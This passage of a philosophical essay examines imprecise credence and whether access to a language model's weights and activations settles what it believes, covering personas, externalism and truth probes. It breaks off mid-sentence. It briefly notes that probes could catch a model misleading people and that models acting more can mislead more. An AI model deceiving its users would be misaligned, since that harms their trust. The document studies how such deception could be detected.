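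Mahtani's account makes it easier to compare two people than Joyce's sets do. Each of Joyce's sets describes one person at one time, so a believer in sets needs an extra rule for when you are more confident of the sardines than your friend is. The rule might require your highest value to be greater than hers, or your lowest value to be greater than her highest. On Mahtani's account, each precise version of English gives both of you a number, perhaps 0.342 and 0.341, and you are determinately more confident if your number is higher on every version.

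Decisions are harder to handle. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs 35p and pays £1 if the neighbour has sardines. Your credence is 0.351 on one precise version of English, so you should accept, but 0.349 on another, so you should decline. Neither choice is therefore determinately rational. The Ellsberg problem is worse. No precise version makes both of the usual preferences true, so the simplest form of the theory implies that people who report those preferences don't have them. Mahtani solves both problems by allowing the rules for rational choice to mention the precise versions. One such rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across all the versions.

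Mahtani replies to the problem of higher-order vagueness that "acceptable way of making English precise" is vague too. We can describe that vagueness in a second language, which is also vague, and so on without end. A supervaluationist can accept this because a correct theory can use vague words. Mahtani argues that people who represent belief with a set of functions can't give the same reply. They rejected a single function because it was too exact, but the set is too exact as well. By the same reasoning, they should replace it with a set of sets, then replace that, and they will never reach a model they can accept. They could instead say that it is vague which functions belong to the set, but Mahtani thinks it would then be simpler to explain everything by vagueness and drop the sets.

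Rinard objected to endless hierarchies by using "absolutely" to cover every level at once. Mahtani doesn't discuss that argument, but her account suggests a reply. Mahtani notes that "determinately true" may not mean the same thing in each language of the series. Rinard therefore needs a language above all the others to talk about every level at once, but the series has no last member. If someone did construct such a language, a supervaluationist would say that "absolutely" is vague in it.

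Rinard could answer with her footnote, but a supervaluationist needn't accept that a borderline case falls short of being as true as possible.

Mahtani's account handles higher-order vagueness better than sets do, but it still has an exact boundary. Excluded middle holds in each of her languages, so "there is an exact boundary" is true in each, even though the boundary's location is never determinate. Rinard wants to deny that there is a boundary at all.

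### Graded and layered models

Lyon thinks that credences are often vaguer than any set of probability functions, and often should be. Suppose you know that an urn of 100 balls contains *about* 30 black ones and that the rest are red or blue. If you knew there were exactly 30, the interval [0, 0.7] might be a reasonable credence that a ball drawn at random will be blue. When you know only that there are about 30, no exact interval seems right. Most of what we learn from other people is vague in this way, which is why Lyon thinks such cases are common.

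He assumes that a credence should match the character of the evidence, and says he knows of no argument for or against this principle. Carr gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose you promise someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and they turn up in a borderline pair. It may be indeterminate whether you owe them the money, but that doesn't mean you have to pay them in some indeterminate way. Similarly, if it is indeterminate which credence the evidence supports, it doesn't follow that your credence should be indeterminate.

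Lyon's model is a fuzzy set of functions, the kind that Rinard criticised in 2013. A curve shows how strongly each number belongs to the person's credence in a proposition. Lyon models his own credence that it will rain with a *beta distribution*, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, which he sets to 21 and 6. The curve peaks at 0.8 and falls smoothly on both sides. The value 0.69 gets about 88% as much weight as 0.7, so the model doesn't include one and exclude the other. Every number between 0 and 1 gets some weight, which also answers Rinard's question about where membership begins.

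But the curve is exact. Lyon admits that his evidence doesn't distinguish 6 from 6.1 as the second number, though using 6.1 would move the peak from 0.8 to about 0.797. The exact shape of the whole curve is therefore arbitrary, as the endpoints were. Lyon accepts this because he thinks numbers, sets and curves are all imperfect models of a person's beliefs, and that none of them is a complete description. He doesn't argue that a description in vague words would also have to leave something out.

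Lyon also tested whether imperfect models can be useful together. He paid 350 people a dollar each to answer 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release or acquit some detained Al-Jazeera journalists by a certain date. For each event they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. He then compared three ways of combining their answers:

1. The plain average of the best guesses.
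2. An average that gives each best guess a weight of 1 minus the width of that person's interval.
3. An average that uses the same weights but replaces each best guess with the midpoint of the interval.

Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.9 with the interval [0.85, 0.95], and Bob's is 0.5 with [0.2, 0.8]. The plain average is 0.7. Ann's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.4, so the weighted average is about 0.78.

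Lyon scored each combined probability by its squared difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Compared with the plain average, weighting the best guesses reduced this error by 7.6% on average (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 11.1%), and using midpoints reduced it by 4.8%. The intervals and the best guesses therefore each contained useful information that the other lacked.

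The result doesn't show what the underlying beliefs are like, because people with exact credences might also give narrower intervals when they had better evidence. Lyon didn't ask anyone for a curve, and he says the experiment needs repeating.

Carr thinks that adding weights to a set of functions turns it back into a precise model. If a function's weight shows how compatible it is with the evidence, the weight could be interpreted as your credence that the evidence supports that function. You would then have ordinary exact credences, some of which are about what it is rational to believe. Lyon denies that his weights are probabilities of this kind, and Carr allows that the two states of mind may differ somewhat.

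The linguist Daniel Lassiter defends another layered approach, *hierarchical Bayesian models*, which assign probabilities to the possible values of other probabilities. These models can distinguish people who would give the same number. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, while Bob thinks that every bias is equally likely. Both have credence 0.5 in heads, but after three heads in a row, Ann's credence is still 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8. The extra layer describes how firmly they hold their opinions, which a single number leaves out. But Bob's opinions about the biases are exact too, and averaging over them gives an exact credence in heads. In the clover example, the model would still need exact opinions about the chances, though nothing about you seems to favour one set of them over another that is almost the same.

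In *Respecting evidence*, Smith (2022) replaces probability functions with *belief functions*. You start with one unit of belief and divide it among groups of possibilities, without having to divide each group's share among its members. Your degree of belief in a proposition is the sum of the shares you give to groups in which it is true in every possibility.

Smith's example is a detective with ten hidden microphones. She hears a woman's voice, but because of a fault, there is only a 10% chance that the recording comes from the crime scene. She gives 0.1 to "a woman did it" and leaves the other 0.9 on the whole list of suspects. Her degree of belief that a man did it is 0, because no evidence points to a man. If she instead learned that the criminals had tossed a biased coin, with a 10% chance of choosing a woman and a 90% chance of choosing a man, she would give 0.1 to a woman and 0.9 to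 a man.

The model distinguishes having no evidence for a proposition from having evidence against it. Smith also uses it to question the inference that if no single probability function fits an agent's beliefs, a set of them does. A single function that isn't a probability function might fit instead. Similarly, some theories of vagueness use one non-classical interpretation of a language, while others use many classical ones.

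But the shares are still exact numbers. The microphone story supplies the number 0.1. When a witness says she saw a woman leave, the share depends on how trustworthy she is and how good her view was, and Smith leaves the details to other work. Nothing similar fixes an exact share for the clover, so belief functions also keep the exactness and only move it to the shares.

### Giving up excluded middle

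Rinard removes the line by giving up the law of excluded middle, which affects much more than descriptions of belief. Suppose two bets have the same prize, one on a coin and one on the clover. If you are more confident of the coin, the bet on the coin is acceptable. If you are not, the bet on the clover is. So at least one of them is acceptable. This argument relies on excluded middle, because it assumes that you either are or are not more confident of the coin. Mathematicians routinely argue in the same way, so Rinard still needs to provide a logic that determines when such arguments are valid.

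Supervaluationists also lose a little of classical logic. On a common version of their theory, an argument is valid if its conclusion is determinately true whenever its premises are. You can then infer "determinately, you are more confident of the coin" from "you are more confident of the coin". Classical logic would also let you reason backwards, from "it is not determinate that you are more confident of the coin" to "you are not more confident of the coin". That inference fails in a borderline case, because the premise is determinately true and the conclusion isn't. But the problem only arises in reasoning with words like "determinately", which ordinary mathematics doesn't use.

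Mahtani's account also has the odd result that you have an exact credence with no determinate value. But this seems a less serious problem than revising logic without a replacement, and the account avoids the epistemicist's claim that hidden facts make one number correct. It therefore looks like the least problematic way to keep a complete description. In practice it is close to Rinard's view, because on both views an observer who states an interval for LUCKY could not determinately be right to add that nothing more specific is accurate.

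| View | Does a complete description in grain exist? | Could anyone know it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, with an exact boundary | No | Nothing visible explains where the boundary is |
| A number defined by bets | Yes, for the bet actually made | Yes | The number may be a whim |
| A number as an idealisation | Only for an idealised person | Perhaps | It doesn't describe the real person accurately |
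| An exhaustive set of functions | Yes, the set | No clear way to find it | Arbitrary endpoints |
| "Credence" as a vague word | Yes, but it is indeterminate which one | No | Some number is your credence, but none determinately is |
| Graded sets | Not in any precise model | Does not arise | An arbitrary curve |
| Hierarchical models, taken literally | Yes, with exact numbers at every level | No clear way to find it | Arbitrary numbers at a higher level |
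| Belief functions, taken literally | Yes, the exact shares | Only where the evidence fixes them | Arbitrary shares in cases like the clover |
| Rinard's view | Not always | Does not arise | Excluded middle fails, with no replacement logic yet |

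## Does full access to a model's internals settle what it believes?

Nothing about you seems to make any one number, interval or curve the right description of your attitude to the clover. A language model looks easier to describe, because everything inside it is already a number.

The best argument that a model's beliefs can be described completely is that anyone with a copy of the model can read all its weights and activations as exact numbers, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the model has beliefs, they presumably depend on these numbers, since there is nothing else inside it. So someone who has the numbers seems to have a complete description of what the model believes.

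In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) show how many numbers are involved when the model Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text. Each of the model's 80 layers has eight channels that bring in information from each of the 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 links, and each link carries 128 numbers, so this single step involves more than eight million numbers. An engineer could print them all, but someone who read them still wouldn't know whether the model believes that Paris is in France.

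Faster calculation would help only up to a point. Chalmers notes that no general method can calculate certain facts about programs, such as whether a given program will ever stop, and a system's attitudes might depend on facts like that. Even a reader who could calculate anything would need a rule for getting from the numbers to the beliefs. The beliefs may also be less exact than the numbers, just as a man's exact height doesn't settle whether he is tall.

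### Solving for the rest

In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem about a man called Karl. We know all the physical facts about Karl but nothing about his mind, and we have to use only those facts to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had named the problem *radical interpretation* a year earlier. Davidson's interpreter has less evidence, because she can use only Karl's behaviour.

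Lewis said that his version of the problem was not a "real-life task", since nobody has that much information about a person's brain. Chalmers describes a computational version that is closer to real life. The interpreter gets a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings, and has to work out the network's attitudes. People who train models already have most of this information.

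People with full access to a model's internals still need principles for interpreting them, and Davidson and Lewis chose different ones. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Davidson thought we have to start by assuming that most of the subject's beliefs are true. Lewis thought we should also attribute the errors we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. These principles usually give similar results for people, who mostly live among the things they talk about. They can conflict for a model, because its developers control its evidence.

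Suppose developers swap the names "Toronto" and "Ottawa" everywhere in the training text, and the trained model writes that Toronto is the capital of Canada and that Ottawa is the country's largest city. Two interpreters can agree about every weight and activation and still disagree about what the model believes. An interpreter who wants to make the model's beliefs true will say that it uses "Toronto" to mean Ottawa and is right about nearly everything. An interpreter who follows Lewis could say that it is wrong about both cities, as we would be if we had learned geography from those texts.

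### Information and use

Philosophers have proposed general principles for what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers divides the main ones into principles about information and principles about use.

According to an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Some neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle, so they represent edges at that angle. Researchers often interpret networks the same way. If a unit is active mainly when the input is about cats, they conclude that it represents cats.

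Theorists interpret "relevant conditions" differently. *Teleological* theorists look at the environment in which a system evolved or learned, while others look at its current environment. In the swapped-names case, the activations for "Toronto" correlated during training with sentences that people had originally written about Ottawa, but when the model is in use they correlate with questions from people who mean Toronto. So the two kinds of theorist could disagree about which city the activations represent. Information principles also work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, which are harder to match with a detectable feature of the input.

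On a use principle, a state represents X if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers test this by changing the state and seeing how the output changes, which can give a different result from looking at correlations. In one study that Chalmers discusses, researchers found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about that bridge, which suggests that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. But other bridges could activate the feature too, which suggests that it represents something a little broader.

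A model can also use information inconsistently. Other researchers edited the model GPT-J so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called". Only some of its behaviour fits the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and we can't determine from a list of its weights how much has to fit for the model to have that belief.

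Another difficulty is that what a system does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Suppose a model can answer a question or decline. It values a correct answer at 1, a wrong answer at −*c* and declining at 0. If its credence that its answer is correct is *p*, it does best to answer when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If the model cares equally about being right and avoiding error (*c* = 1), answering shows only that its credence is above 0.5. If an error is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good, answering shows its credence is above 0.9. An interpreter who knows neither the model's credence nor its values can explain the same answer with many combinations of the two. Observing more choices would rule out some combinations, but only if she assumes the model's values stay the same from one choice to the next.

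Theorists increasingly combine information with use. In Chalmers's own theory, information is central to perception, and use (in the form of the inferences a thinker makes) is central to thought. Combining them rules out some interpretations that either would allow alone. But theorists must then decide how to weigh the two when they conflict, as they do for the bridge. A model that takes in only text has nothing like ordinary perception of bridges or cities, so Chalmers's theory would have to rely mostly on use for such a model.

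Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. If they are right, there is a good case that models represent things. Even then, the theories might assign different contents to the same state, or might not assign it an exact content at all.

### Facts outside the weights

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what we think about depends partly on our surroundings, a view called *externalism*. He imagined Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. When you say "water", you mean H₂O, but your double on Twin Earth means XYZ, even if the two of you are alike on the inside.

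Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model on the same text, word for word, and end up with identical weights. If externalism applies to models, one model has beliefs about H₂O and the other has beliefs about XYZ. Comparing their weights would not reveal this difference.

The outside facts may concern people more than chemistry. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch thinks that a name in a model's output refers to whatever the people who wrote the training texts meant by it. A chain of communication connects their use of the name to the model's. For the model with the swapped names, it is unclear whether we should follow that chain back to the original writers, who meant Ottawa, or to the developers, who replaced "Ottawa" with "Toronto".

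Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the idea that models can borrow meaning in this way. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

Interpreters have ways to work around externalism in practice. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the interpreter's evidence, and developers can keep a record of their training data. Where the facts are missing, an interpreter can use *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states. She could say that both models have beliefs about "the clear liquid around here" without specifying its chemistry. That description would be accurate for both models but less specific than one that included the missing facts.

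### The clover again

Rinard's argument about the clover is about people, and applying it to language models is a step that she doesn't take. Suppose we want to know a model's credence that a user, Maria, will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. There are at least four quantities we could measure, with invented results:

- **Token probability.** We ask whether Maria will find one and read off the probability that the next token is "Yes". It is 0.012.
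- **Stated probability.** We ask the model for a number, and it writes 0.001.
- **Betting threshold.** We offer bets that pay £1 if she finds a clover. The model accepts them at any price up to 0.5p, which corresponds to 0.005.
- **Probe output.** We feed the model's activations into a probe that estimates how likely the model takes a sentence to be. The probe gives 0.03.

Assume that every method gives the right answer for coins, so that a coin with bias 0.007 always gets 0.007. Each method then sets an exact bias above which the model is more confident that the coin will land heads than that Maria will find a clover, but this threshold differs between methods. When the bias is 0.007, the model is more confident in heads if we go by its stated probability or its bets, but not if we go by the token probability or the probe.

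A supervaluationist could treat the four methods as acceptable ways of making "more confident" precise. The model would then be determinately more confident of any coin with a bias above 0.03, since all four methods agree about those coins. But there are many other methods. We could count "yes" as well as "Yes", reword the question, or train the probe on another layer or on slightly different sentences. One method might give a threshold of 0.031, and another 0.0312. Nothing about the model seems to determine which methods are acceptable, so the line at 0.03 is as arbitrary as the endpoints of an interval were for you.

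The vagueness therefore remains even though every measurement is exact. This is unsurprising, because Rinard never claimed that anything in a person's brain is inexact. A neuroscientist with a perfect record of your neurons and an engineer with a perfect record of a model's activations would both still have to say which physical differences matter for confidence.

A high probability for a word needn't reflect what the model takes to be true, as in the nursery-rhyme example. So we can't treat the token probability as the model's belief just because it is the only one of the four that every language model computes by design.

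Researchers can also settle the matter by stipulating that, in their experiment, "credence" means the probability of "Yes" after a particular prompt. Their description is then complete in grain by definition, which may be all they need to compare two versions of a model. But some useful questions no longer make sense. If a model's credence is defined as the probability it states, the two can never differ, so nobody could catch the model misleading people by comparing them.

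Discovering that one quantity is the model's credence would matter much more. Physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its moving molecules, and they could have found otherwise. Researchers might similarly find one quantity inside a model that changes with the evidence, roughly obeys the rules of probability, and drives the model's statements, bets and other choices. They would then have a strong reason to call that quantity its credence. If the quantity had a single value, the model might have an exact credence in the clover, in which case Rinard's argument would fail.

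Knowing a model's internals exactly makes it easier to look for an exact credence, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one. If two neighbouring layers contained slightly different candidates for that credence and the model used both, researchers would again have to choose between them, though the range of disagreement would be much smaller than in the invented example.

### Does a model believe anything?

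All of this assumes that there are beliefs to describe. Some people think a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational believer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces this view, *interpretationism*, to Davidson and to Daniel Dennett, who wrote that such a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The paper compares interpretationists with philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions to act. Both groups care about what a system would do in a wide range of situations.

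For an interpretationist, access to the weights is useful because it lets researchers run the model in new situations. But on this view, the weights contain no further facts about belief that could override the behavioural evidence. If two interpretations are equally simple and fit all of the model's possible behaviour equally well, nothing else seems to favour one over the other. An interpretationist could then count what the two have in common as a complete description, though it may be much less specific than people hoped.

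Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give one reason to take this view of models seriously. They first defend the idea that a model is like a photocopier, and that even its new sentences inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. But models sometimes seem to refer to new things, which is hard for this idea to explain. If a model invents a name for something and keeps using it, there may be no earlier human use from which the name could inherit its meaning. An interpretationist can explain the apparent reference by saying that the model has beliefs and intentions of its own.

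Herrmann and Levinstein look beyond a model's outputs for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps determine the output. They don't claim that every believer must have one. They look inside because a model's behaviour gives an interpreter relatively little evidence, while its internals are open to inspection. They wrote in 2024, and models that run code and search the web now provide more behavioural evidence. But a model that acts more can also mislead in more ways, so their reason for looking inside still seems sound.

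They also answer a common argument that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people track the truth because doing so helps with that. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. The argument therefore fails, though this doesn't show that any particular model has beliefs.

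Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, so "belief-like" is also vague. There may be no exact point at which a representation starts to count as a belief, so a list of a model's beliefs could have borderline entries regardless of how confident the model is.

Chalmers's generalised attitudes avoid the dispute about minds. His later work uses a related idea, the *quasi-belief*. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of real belief, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what his new word means. The notion is so undemanding that using it requires few philosophical commitments. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as saying that even a robot vacuum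 cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of a flat.

Congdon, a blogger, thinks the notion of quasi-belief applies too easily to be of much use. If we tell a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs change at once, so he would rather say that it predicts what a character would write. He has a point about explanation, since calling something a quasi-belief doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. But quick changes don't show that there was nothing to describe before the instruction. Chalmers also allows for answers that vary with the prompt. He compares them with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where people sometimes have no settled belief about a question, only something that depends on the context.

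Others deny that ordinary chatbots have beliefs at all, or at least advise against saying that they do. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that a simple chatbot can't fully take part in the practice of finding out what is true because it doesn't share our world. It can't, for example, check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks this reason for caution gradually weakens as developers give models cameras, web access and other ways to interact with the world. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he recommends describing a simple chatbot as playing the role of something with beliefs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a chatbot's outputs as meaningful only within a kind of make-believe.

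If a model has no beliefs, a blank page is a complete and accurate description of them, by the definitions of accuracy and coverage. The numbers inside the model would still matter, because an employer, for example, would want to know which of them led it to reject an applicant. If Shanahan is right that the reasons for caution weaken gradually, there may be no exact stage in a model's development at which a blank page stops being a complete description of its beliefs.

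### Whose beliefs?

If you tell a chatbot that your dog is called Biscuit and it uses the name correctly ten minutes later, something seems to have acquired a belief about your dog. The trained model in general didn't acquire it, because the weights didn't change and the same model has no information about Biscuit in its other conversations. A description of all the beliefs therefore has to start by specifying who or what has them.

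In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can move between computers in New York, Texas and California, and a single computer handles many conversations at once.

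That leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model running one conversation on whatever hardware is available. But some services switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of steps that each receive the conversation so far from the previous step. A thread can continue when the model changes.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is the better choice. As a model processes a conversation, it stores the results of its computations for each token and uses them later. These results can contain information that the transcript doesn't. In one example, Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written a word of the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". If a different model had taken over after the first two words, it would have had to read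 the transcript and make its own plan, and it might have ended the line with "habit".

When the same model moves to another computer, it usually has to process the transcript again too, but because its weights are the same, it reconstructs nearly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a virtual instance can survive a change of computer, but that a change of model introduces a new mind, if any minds are involved at all.

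Congdon would divide things more finely. Many models send different tokens through different sets of weights, and he expects that a conversation would remain coherent even if two separate models took turns writing tokens, though he says he hasn't tested this. Beckmann and Butlin note that all tokens in a model with several sets of weights still share a mechanism for carrying information forward. Two separate models wouldn't share one, so their coherent text would be weak evidence of a single believer.

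Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists in a 2025 paper. They look for the entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires to them, according to Beckmann and Butlin. The model as a whole fails this test because its behaviour varies so much between conversations, but individual instances do well. Goldstein and Lederman propose that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it.

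Beckmann and Butlin reply that this doesn't predict some sudden changes of character. A *persona*, in their sense, is a stable and recognisable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. During a long conversation a model can drift into another persona without any instruction to do so. They therefore add two candidates that are defined by personas:

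| Who has the beliefs? | What is it? | What follows for a description? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights | It leaves out anything learned in one conversation |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | It mixes many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation | It ends if another model takes over |
| Thread | Linked steps of one conversation | It may change abruptly if the model changes |
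| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | It ends if the persona changes |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms at work in a model whenever a given persona is active | It covers many conversations |

Beckmann and Butlin cite work that found a direction in activation space separating claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. This direction depended on the active persona, so an accurate reading might describe the beliefs of the assistant, or of a villain, rather than those of the model as a whole. Andreas (2022) had already argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs of whoever wrote a text. If a model is reading an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a researcher might find "the Earth is flat" represented inside it, but this could be part of the model's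 representation of the author's beliefs.

There are good reasons not to count every persona as a separate believer. After an iron rod went through his skull, the railway worker Phineas Gage reportedly changed so much that friends said he was "no longer Gage", yet we normally say he was the same man. He also kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to the stored states from earlier in the conversation. If the persona were a separate believer, it would start with someone else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin think this is a real objection to the instance-persona view but don't think it is decisive. They treat the virtual instance and both kinds of persona as serious candidates for the believer.

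I think the Biscuit example favours the virtual instance for describing what a model has picked up in a conversation. A description of the weights alone would leave out the dog, and the model could retain the dog's name after a change of persona. The active persona may matter more for predicting how the model will answer moral questions.

The persona views also bring back the problem of sharp lines. In one test conversation, a model drifted over many turns from the assistant towards a character that claimed to be conscious. Researchers could measure its position at every step, but we can't tell from those measurements at which token the assistant's beliefs ended and the new character's began. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas occupy separate regions with natural boundaries, which would make the question easier to answer. So far they have only partial evidence for such regions, and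 even natural boundaries could be blurred.

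## What can a probe recover, and what does it leave open?

After deciding whose beliefs to describe, an observer still has to translate activations into a statement such as "it takes this sentence to be true". Researchers mostly do this with probes. The simplest kind is *linear*, and building one requires only labelled sentences and access to the model's activations.

### Building a linear probe

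Researchers start with sentences that people have labelled true (1) or false (0), such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (1) and "Rome is the name of a country" (0). They feed each sentence to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, since only that token can draw on the whole sentence. The record for each sentence is a list of numbers, *h*, which can be thousands of entries long.

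The probe multiplies each entry of *h* by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *w* is the list of the probe's weights. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the sentences labelled true and close to 0 for the others. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

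Suppose *h* had only two entries, and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A sentence with *h* = (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe classifies the sentence as true. A sentence with *h* = (0.2, 1.4) gets a total of −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, so the probe classifies it as false. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activation lies.

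A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training sentences, so researchers test it on sentences they held back, ideally ones about another subject. They report its accuracy or its *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

If a probe scores well, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives him stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of each tip, so his forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's advice. But they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because his uncle buys shares based on the tips.

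The last step is therefore to intervene. While the model is running, a researcher adds a multiple of *w* to *h*, or subtracts one, and looks at how the output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence that the model was using what the probe found.

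### Worlds with a fixed list of questions

Decoding comes closest to a complete description when the world is small enough for researchers to list every question about it. The board game Othello has 64 squares, and each is empty or holds a black or a white disc. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of legal moves and never showed it a board. Probes could recover the state of almost every square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. Herrmann and Levinstein count Othello among the successes of probing in areas other than belief.

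Linear probes did poorly at first because researchers trained them to detect whether the piece on a square was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether the piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. So researchers needed the right categories for describing what was on each square, as well as a complete list of squares.

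In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt applied a similar idea to short texts. Their *propositional probes* use a fixed list of names and properties, such as jobs and countries. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes detect the names and jobs, and a further step matches each job to a name, producing a list of propositions such as "Greg works as a nurse". In some tests where a misleading prompt made the model answer wrongly, the decoded propositions were still correct.

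Also in 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues studied probabilities rather than yes-or-no facts. They trained transformers, the kind of network that language models use, on the output of *hidden Markov processes*. Such a process prints symbols that depend on a hidden, randomly changing state. For example, a machine might have a fair coin and a loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It tosses one of them, prints the result, and then switches coins with probability 0.1. An ideal observer who starts at 50:50 and sees one head should give a probability of 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, that the loaded coin was tossed. Allowing for a possible switch, she should give it about 0.61 for the next toss. In this way, every sequence of symbols determines an exact probability. Shai and colleagues found that a linear function of the activations closely matches the ideal observer's probabilities, even for processes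 where those probabilities form a fractal.

In all three cases, the researchers chose the questions and knew the correct answer to each. For the hidden Markov processes, the machine's rules even determined exactly how confident an ideal observer should be, which gave the researchers a number to compare with the activations. Nothing similar is available for the clover. These descriptions are also complete only for the chosen questions. For example, a perfect table of Othello squares doesn't show whether the network represents who is winning.

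### The missing negations

Nobody can list every question in ordinary language, so researchers looked for a general signal of truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, was more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they repeated this for five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. The probes did well on subjects left out of their training, which suggested that they detected a general signal of truth.

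Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and again got good results, including 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. But the data contained hardly any negations. When they tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the positive versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

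A probe that ignored the word "not" would have fallen from about 82% accuracy to about 18% on negated sentences, so the original probes were not just ignoring it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, point to the lack of negations in the probes' training data. They found two directions in activation space that track truth. One does so for sentences in general, and the other reverses for negated sentences.

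An invented example with two activations shows how this can mislead a probe. The first activation is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second equals the first for affirmative sentences and has the opposite sign for negated ones. On affirmative sentences, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) both classify everything correctly. But a true negated sentence has activations (1, −1), for which the first set of weights gives 1 (true) and the second gives −1 (false). The second probe is wrong about every negated sentence, and the affirmative data could not have revealed this.

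### Searching without labels

Another drawback of labels is that they record what people take to be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels by relying on logic. If a model represents "yes" as the right answer to a question, it should represent "no" as the wrong one.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "yes" activations from every "yes" text and the average "no" activations from every "no" text, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe gives the two texts the scores *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

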